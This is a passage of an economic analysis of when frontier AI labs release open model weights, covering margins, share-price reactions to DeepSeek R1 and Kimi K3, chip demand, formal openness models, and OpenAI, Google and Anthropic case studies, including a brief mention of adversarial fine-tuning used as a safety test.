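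Margins after serving costs would be the best test, but published figures vary too widely to show a trend. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue as gross profit. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gave a far higher figure after the filing. Either PitchBook's estimate was badly wrong or the two measured different things.

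Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which also reflects the cost of training and staff, fell from 19% to 15%. The company attributes the fall mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under multi-year contracts. If it cost 16% more, the extra came to about $0.7 billion, enough to explain the whole fall. But adding back the $600 million lost to lower prices would also restore about three of the four percentage points, assuming customers would have used Claude just as much at the old prices. Lower prices may therefore have contributed more to the fall than Anthropic suggests.

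The expensive rentals are also evidence that Anthropic was not losing customers. A lab with falling demand would have spare computers, and would have no reason to rent more at a premium unless it needed them for training.

OpenAI made large losses in both quarters, but its revenue grew by about 49% while its adjusted costs grew by about 24%. Its price cuts therefore didn't stop revenue from growing faster than costs, though they may have reduced its margin on each token. Its sources of revenue were also changing. OpenAI's president said that sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of revenue. In August, the company said its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

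A fall in prices could hurt Anthropic much more in future. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time. If Anthropic's prices had been 10% lower in the third quarter, with the same use and costs, it would have lost $1.7 billion of revenue and two-thirds of its adjusted profit.

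Investors accepted that risk when Anthropic listed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares rose 17% on the first day, as American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors already knew about Kimi K3 and the price cuts, and evidently still expected large profits. The first-day gain is weaker evidence of this than the amount raised, because companies often sell new shares for less than the market will pay.

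### How share prices reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices can also show which companies investors expect a free model to hurt. Taboga compared price changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but prices reacted only after people had tested it, so Taboga measured from the close of trading on 24 January to the close on 27 January. For K3, released on 16 July 2026, Taboga measured from the close on 15 July to that on 17 July.

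| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI futures | None | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic futures | None | −1.8% |
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
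| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |

Taboga interprets R1 mainly as news about the cost of making AI. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost $5.576 million, not counting earlier research, while outsiders estimated that GPT-4's training cost about $79 million. Investors inferred that AI companies would need fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia shares. They reacted more to the claimed training efficiency than to the free weights, and a closed model with the same claimed costs might have worried them just as much.

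K3 came with no such claim, but it showed that another company could supply a model close to the frontier. Shares in Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open-weight model until then, and MiniMax fell most. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but earn most of their money from other businesses, and their shares hardly moved. Taboga concludes that free models shift profits from companies that depend on selling models to companies that own complements.

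The American figures fit this conclusion less well. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a strong free model from another company should have helped it, yet its shares fell further than the futures linked to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before either company had listed, and may have had too few buyers and sellers to give reliable prices. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on two Chinese companies that had been listed for only about six months.

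Other news could also explain some of the price changes. Companies were reporting results in both periods. In July 2026 investors were revaluing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Nvidia fell less than the chip index around K3's release, so K3 may have had little to do with Nvidia's decline. Economists usually subtract the price change they would have expected without the event, but Taboga reports the raw changes and doesn't claim that the models caused them.

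Investors also reacted to K3 before Moonshot had released its weights, so the price changes reflect both a strong model that only Moonshot was selling and the company's promise to publish the weights later.

### Chip sales after prices fell

The fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025 amounted to a prediction that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips. Whether it does depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices, because

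spending on chips = tokens processed × chip cost per token

If the chip cost per token falls by 90%, total spending on chips stays the same if people use ten times as many tokens and doubles if they use 20 times as many. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when more efficient use of a resource increases the total amount people use.

Taboga reports that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Anthropic's rush to rent computers suggests that demand was still strong after K3's release. R1 didn't lead to a lasting fall in chip demand, but this doesn't prove that free models caused the increase. AI companies also buy chips for training, for closed models, and in anticipation of demand that may never come.

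The growth in chip sales is also poor evidence that free models are moving income from the labs to chipmakers, because the labs' sales grew faster than Nvidia's, although from a much lower starting point. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by 86% over that year. In the year to September 2026, OpenAI's nearly tripled and Anthropic's grew 12-fold.

The two labs together, however, made an adjusted operating loss of about $8.4 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's accounts show one way labs' revenue passes to companies that own computers. When computing is scarce, a growing lab has to pay a high price for it, whether or not a free model is also forcing down what the lab can charge.

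## When a frontier lab would release its own weights

OpenAI has released the weights of a few language models and Anthropic has released none, although both compete with free models from other developers. A frontier lab that releases weights gives away the kind of product it sells, so it usually has more to lose than a chipmaker or an advertising company. A release can still make financial sense if the model would soon have earned little anyway.

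### The decision rule

A lab that cared only about profit would release a model's weights if

profit added on complements + value of outside improvements + value of harm to rivals > profit lost on paid sales + cost of being unable to withdraw the model

The complements to a frontier lab's free model include its apps, its agent products and its larger models, which a customer may buy after building something on the free one. Outside developers might also make improvements, such as faster software for running the free model, which the lab could use for its paid models if they share a design.

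Harm to rivals benefits a lab because a weakened rival takes fewer sales from it later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered such harm in October 2022, when he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. In an email to the board, disclosed in a lawsuit and quoted by Willison (2026), Altman wanted to act before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." OpenAI didn't release an open-weight language model until almost three years later, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked.

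A lab that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but it can't reverse a release. If someone later finds a dangerous use for the model, some of the harm will fall on strangers at no expense to the lab, so a responsible lab would give this risk more weight than profit alone would justify.

Money a lab has already spent on research isn't a cost of releasing its weights. Altman called OpenAI's free models "the result of billions of dollars of research", according to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI had spent that money whether or not it released them.

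### A cheap model and a flagship

Suppose a lab's cheapest model earns $500 million a year after serving costs, and the lab expects rivals' open-weight models to take 80% of that whatever it does. Releasing the model's weights would then cost the lab at most the remaining $100 million a year from that model.

Suppose the release would add $90 million of profit on the lab's apps and larger models, $20 million in outside improvements and $20 million from weaker rivals. If the lab values the loss of its option to withdraw the model at $10 million, total gains of $130 million exceed total costs of $110 million, and it should release. But if rivals would take only 70% of the model's sales while it stayed closed, opening it would cost the lab $150 million in sales, and the lab should keep it closed. A manager who wants to release a model can therefore justify it by slightly overestimating the sales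 that rivals would take anyway.

The lab should also compare releasing the weights with its best alternative, which may be a price cut. If cutting the price would preserve $180 million of the profit instead of $100 million, releasing the weights costs the lab $180 million. A free model may also draw customers away from the lab's more expensive models. Losing 2% of a middle tier that earns $2 billion would cost another $40 million, enough to cancel the gain in the example.

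The same sum usually rules out releasing a flagship.

| | Cheap model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit without free rivals | $500 million | $5,000 million |
| Share that rivals' free models will take anyway | 80% | 10% |
| Most that opening can cost in lost sales | $100 million | $4,500 million |

The lab could keep some flagship customers by hosting the model itself. If half of them stayed and the lab earned half as much from each, it would lose about $3.4 billion instead of $4.5 billion. The gains needed to offset that loss would still be about 26 times those needed for the cheap model.

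A lab loses less revenue by releasing a flagship model's weights as the model ages. Anthropic earns more than 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old, so releasing a year-old Claude model would risk little of the revenue that model earns. But the release might undercut newer models. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, it rated the model equal to the three-week-old Fable 5.1 on most work, so free weights for Fable 5.1 would have competed directly with Opus 5.5.

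### A customer that learns one model

Openness also affects what customers do later. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this as a two-period game with three players. An incumbent lab sets a fee and decides how open to make its model. A deployer, a company that builds a product on the model, decides how much effort to put into adapting it. In the second period, an entrant offers another model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

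Openness in this theory covers anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. It encourages the deployer to use the incumbent's model more in the first period. But published tools and designs also make the entrant's model easier to adopt, because the deployer can reuse some of its work. The deployer's experience has the opposite effect, since a team that has spent a year learning one family of models can adapt the next version more cheaply. The deployer stays with the incumbent if

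k × Q ≥ η

where Q is how much it used the model in the first period, k is how strongly that use lowers the later cost of adapting the same family, and η is how open the incumbent made the model.

The incumbent has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, the incumbent is fully open and charges a high fee, and the deployer then leaves. In Defend, it charges a high fee and keeps just enough secret to retain the deployer. In Dominate, it charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that it can be fairly open and still keep the deployer. With one set of example values from the paper, the incumbent earns the following profits.

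| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness chosen (maximum 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.81 | 8.05 | 7.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | 1.41 |

When experience matters little, the incumbent opens fully because keeping the deployer would cost too much. When it matters more, the incumbent becomes secretive. When it matters a great deal, the incumbent can open up again because the deployer's own experience keeps it from leaving.

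In the last case, a law requiring full openness could backfire, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. At k = 0.26, full openness would make the entrant's model so easy to adopt that the incumbent couldn't keep the deployer even by charging a low fee, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's use of the model would fall from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rise from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. The total benefit to the three firms and their users would fall by about 3%.

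With these values the trap is narrow. At k = 0.25, the same law would raise the total benefit by 6%. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can transfer some of its experience to another model, as Lindy did when it reused its tests and replayed tasks on several candidate models.

A lab deciding whether to publish weights should treat Harvest with caution, because in it the incumbent keeps charging a high fee for a fully open model, which other hosts would undercut under a permissive licence. Harvest is more realistic for a lab that publishes tools and documentation but not weights, or one whose licence makes hosts pay, as Moonshot's does. The theory also assumes that the two models are about equally capable and that the deployer doesn't plan ahead, so it offers little guidance on a flagship with a clear lead.

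Xu and colleagues also consider an incumbent that owns the deployer's application. This incumbent chooses full openness because its own application can't switch to the entrant. This helps explain why a lab with a large application business might be more willing to open a model, though the merged firm in the theory has no outside customers to lose.

### A regulator that rewards openness

Legal duties can also affect a lab's decision to release its weights. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, unless the developer charges for the models. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ask when such an exemption would persuade a developer to release a model openly.

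A regulator first announces a minimum level of openness and a penalty for models below it. A "generalist", the developer of a general-purpose model, bargains with a "specialist" over how to split revenue. The generalist then chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1, and the specialist improves the model for a particular field. Without a penalty, the generalist's payoff is

[εω + (δ − c)(1 − ω)] × A − aω

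Here a is the model's performance before the specialist improves it, and A is its performance afterwards. The revenue the two firms share also equals A. The generalist's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its reputational benefit from an open one is ε, and the hosting cost is c. The last term, aω, is the cost of documenting the model, releasing it and managing the safety risks. The specialist can improve an open model much more cheaply than a closed one.

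Suppose δ is 0.5, and ε and c are both 0.1. A weak model with a starting performance of 0.05 earns the generalist 0.020 if it stays almost closed and 0.031 if it is half open, because the specialist then makes it more than four times as good. A strong model with a starting performance of 1 earns 0.40 if it stays almost closed. If it is half open, it loses 0.21, because the specialist improves it by less than a fifth and the generalist gives up much of its revenue. Qiu and colleagues reach the same general conclusion when the firms bargain over δ. They cite Google's weaker open models and stronger closed ones as an example.

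This result depends partly on the assumption that a better model costs proportionally more to release. In the example, half opening is profitable only for models that start below about 0.07. Without the release cost, it would be profitable for models that start below about 0.29. The strongest models would stay closed in either case, but a developer that could release models cheaply and safely would open many more of the rest.

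Penalties don't always increase openness, and a higher openness threshold can produce less of it than a lower one. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.1, the owner of a strong model complies if the penalty is above 0.12. If the threshold is 0.5, compliance loses money, so the owner stays closed and pays any penalty up to 0.40, and leaves the market if the penalty is higher. For weak models, Qiu and colleagues find that some penalties leave both firms better off, because the penalty also changes how they split the revenue. For strong models, successful regulation mostly moves money from the generalist to the specialist.

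This theory has only one generalist, so no free rival can take its sales. A frontier lab in late 2026 does face free rivals, which gives it a stronger reason to release the weights of a cheap model than the theory's payoffs suggest.

### What OpenAI gave away

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's paid reasoning models, on the main reasoning tests. The larger model can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

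The best commercial explanation for OpenAI's release of free open-weight models is that it stood to lose few sales. VentureBeat reported that most customers of OpenAI's API already used other developers' open models alongside its paid ones, although OpenAI wouldn't say how many. Brad Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer, had said in the spring that developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI couldn't sell much to customers whose data had to stay in-house, so it lost little revenue by giving them a model. It launched GPT-5 two days after the release, so the free models competed mainly with paid models that it was about to replace.

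OpenAI was also protected by its income from outside the API. VentureBeat put its annualised revenue at $13 billion in August, up from $10 billion in June, with $2.9 billion, or between 22% and 29% of the total, coming from the API. Most of the rest came from ChatGPT, whose subscribers were unlikely to leave for a text-only model they had to install themselves.

The gain on complements is harder to see. OpenAI said in its announcement that the open models "complement our hosted models" and recommended the paid API to customers who wanted images, built-in tools or close integration. It made gpt-oss compatible with the same programming interface, so a developer who starts with the free model can move to a paid one with less work. But OpenAI earns nothing from supporting gpt-oss, because it refers users who have problems to online communities or to the makers of the software they use (OpenAI).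 It also gets no usage data when a model runs on someone else's computers.

A free model may have helped OpenAI by taking users from rivals' free models. VentureBeat thought OpenAI hoped to win these users back, and Taboga describes open releases by American labs as partly a response to DeepSeek R1. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, found in April 2026 that adoption of gpt-oss-120b and one of Nvidia's models was 17 to 20 times the report's benchmark for models of their size. Adoption of DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 was well below the benchmarks for their sizes. OpenAI reached many developers, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of them later bought anything from it.

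Safety tests also informed OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b, according to the company. OpenAI imitated an attacker by training a copy of the model on specialised biology and hacking data until it stopped refusing dangerous requests. The copy stayed below the level of ability that OpenAI classes as "High" risk, and three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. This is a sensible test of the last term in the rule, but it covers only the methods available in 2025, and attackers may find better ones.

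In October 2025, OpenAI released another pair of free models, which check text against safety rules that a developer writes (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). These are closer to a true complement, because a company that can filter harmful requests cheaply can more easily offer a product built on any model, including OpenAI's paid ones.

OpenAI has more recently favoured price cuts. Its list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 (OpenAI) includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but no new open-weight model. Luna looks like the natural candidate for an open release, since free models compete with it most directly. OpenAI cut its price instead, which kept Luna's customers on OpenAI's own service and preserved the right to change the price or withdraw the model. After the September cut, Luna was cheaper than DeepSeek's own service for V4.1 Flash, so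 OpenAI may no longer have expected free models to take 80% of its sales.

A flagship model would fail the safety part of the rule even if the commercial terms were favourable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards, but anyone with a copy of the weights could remove them.

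### Google and Anthropic

Google sells its Gemini models and gives away a family of smaller ones called Gemma. Habibi found the same division in the Stanford catalogue, where Google kept its larger and flagship models closed while continuing to open smaller ones. Low lost sales and profit on complements are the terms of the rule that fit this case best. A customer who needs Gemini's full ability won't be satisfied with a much smaller model, while a developer who adapts Gemma may later rent Google's computers or build an Android app. Google hasn't shown how much Gemma adds to those businesses, so the evidence for low lost sales is stronger than the evidence for profit on complements. Google also set conditions on the use of Gemma 2, which gave it slightly more control than OpenAI has over gpt-oss.

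Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model. In July 2026 it published a statement giving safety reasons for caution about open weights in general. These reasons are strong for Fable or Opus, whose hacking ability could do real damage, but much weaker for a small or outdated Claude model that is no more capable than the free models already available. Safety alone therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't released one of these weaker models.

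Commercial incentives can explain why Anthropic would be less inclined than OpenAI to release a free model. In August 2025, Anthropic's API accounted for $3.1 billion of its $5 billion in annualised revenue, or 62%, according to VentureBeat. That was more than twice OpenAI's share. A free model would therefore put a larger share of Anthropic's revenue at risk, and Anthropic had no consumer app on the scale of ChatGPT to benefit from it. A release might also help competitors work out how Anthropic designs its models.

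Habibi's theory predicts that a firm with a wide lead has an incentive to slow open models down. Amodei has denied that protecting American AI companies from competition was ever his goal. Anthropic has worked with the research company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. If the methods worked and Anthropic still released no weights, even for its small models, commercial reasons would become the more likely explanation for withholding them.

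### Free tools around a closed model

Frontier labs give away other things more readily than weights. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other software. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, and Anthropic later passed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

A model and its connections are complements. Claude is more useful to an accountant if it can read the firm's ledgers, and it uses more tokens when it does. Without a standard, each harness needs a separate connector for each tool, so 10 harnesses and 1,000 tools require 10,000 connectors. A standard reduces that to 1,010, one for each harness and each tool. Models become cheaper to connect, and the labs sell more use of their closed models.

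A standard also helps rivals, because a company that has connected its ledgers to Claude can connect another model to them almost as easily. Whether the lab gains depends on how much the whole market grows. Suppose customers spend $2.5 billion a year on work that uses outside tools, and a lab has 40% of it, or $1 billion. If a common standard increases spending by half but reduces the lab's share to 35%, its sales rise to about $1.3 billion. If spending grows by only 10% and the lab's share still drops to 35%, its sales fall slightly.

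Giving the protocol away probably made it more valuable to Anthropic, because OpenAI would have been reluctant to depend on a connection method that its closest competitor could restrict or charge for. The protocol also works with free models. VentureBeat noted that people running gpt-oss on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, could use the protocol to choose which browser the model searched with.

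OpenAI did something similar with agent software in April 2025, when it published the code of its Codex command-line tool, a harness for programmers. Outsiders can fix bugs in it, check what it does with their files and adapt it to their own work, for example by connecting it to other developers' models. Most people who install it will presumably still use OpenAI's models, which it suits best, and pay OpenAI for tokens or a subscription.

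The labs are more careful about opening the parts of their products that keep customers. Anthropic opened its protocol to everyone but limited the cheap usage included in Claude subscriptions to its own apps.

### What would change a lab's decision

The conditions below would make a release more or less attractive. Each has a sign that outsiders or the lab itself could look for.

| Condition | Effect on opening a model | What would show it |
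|---|---|---|
| Short capability lag | For: paid sales will soon shrink anyway | Free models match new closed ones on customers' own work within weeks |
| Large income from applications | For: more complements gain, and less revenue is at risk | Subscriptions, advertising and agent products grow faster than metered access |
| A tier that free models already undercut | For: little profit is left to lose | Customers keep leaving a cheap model even after price cuts |
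| More demand for the model than the lab can serve | For: other hosts take work the lab would have turned away | Waiting lists, paused sign-ups or strict limits on that model |
| Income mainly from selling access | Against: the lab gives away its main product | Metered sales make up most of its revenue |
| A durable lead | Against: the model can earn a premium for longer | Customers pay much more than for free models many months after launch |
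| Too few computers for its other products | Against: the lab can't profit from the customers a free model attracts | Costly short-notice rentals, or tight limits on its apps |
| Dangerous capabilities | Against: the lab can't withdraw the model or enforce safeguards | A copy retrained for harm passes a risk threshold in testing |

Dangerous capabilities can outweigh every other factor in the table as a reason to withhold a model's weights. This holds even when open models lag only slightly behind the frontier, although the case for withholding is weaker if an equally dangerous free model is already available. Mozilla and Epoch AI both put the general lag at about four months in 2026. That gives a lab time to charge a premium for a new flagship, but it is short enough to make an ageing cheap model a reasonable candidate for release.

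A shortage of computers can favour a release because the lab loses less when customers move to other hosts, as in Moonshot's case. It can also count against one because it limits the lab's gain on complements. An extra $100 million of app sales might bring $60 million of profit on computers the lab already rents, but only $10 million on computers it has to rent at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-notice computing in the third quarter of 2026. It might lose little if some users of its cheapest model moved to free hosts, but it would also struggle to profit from the extra demand that a free Claude model brought to its other products.
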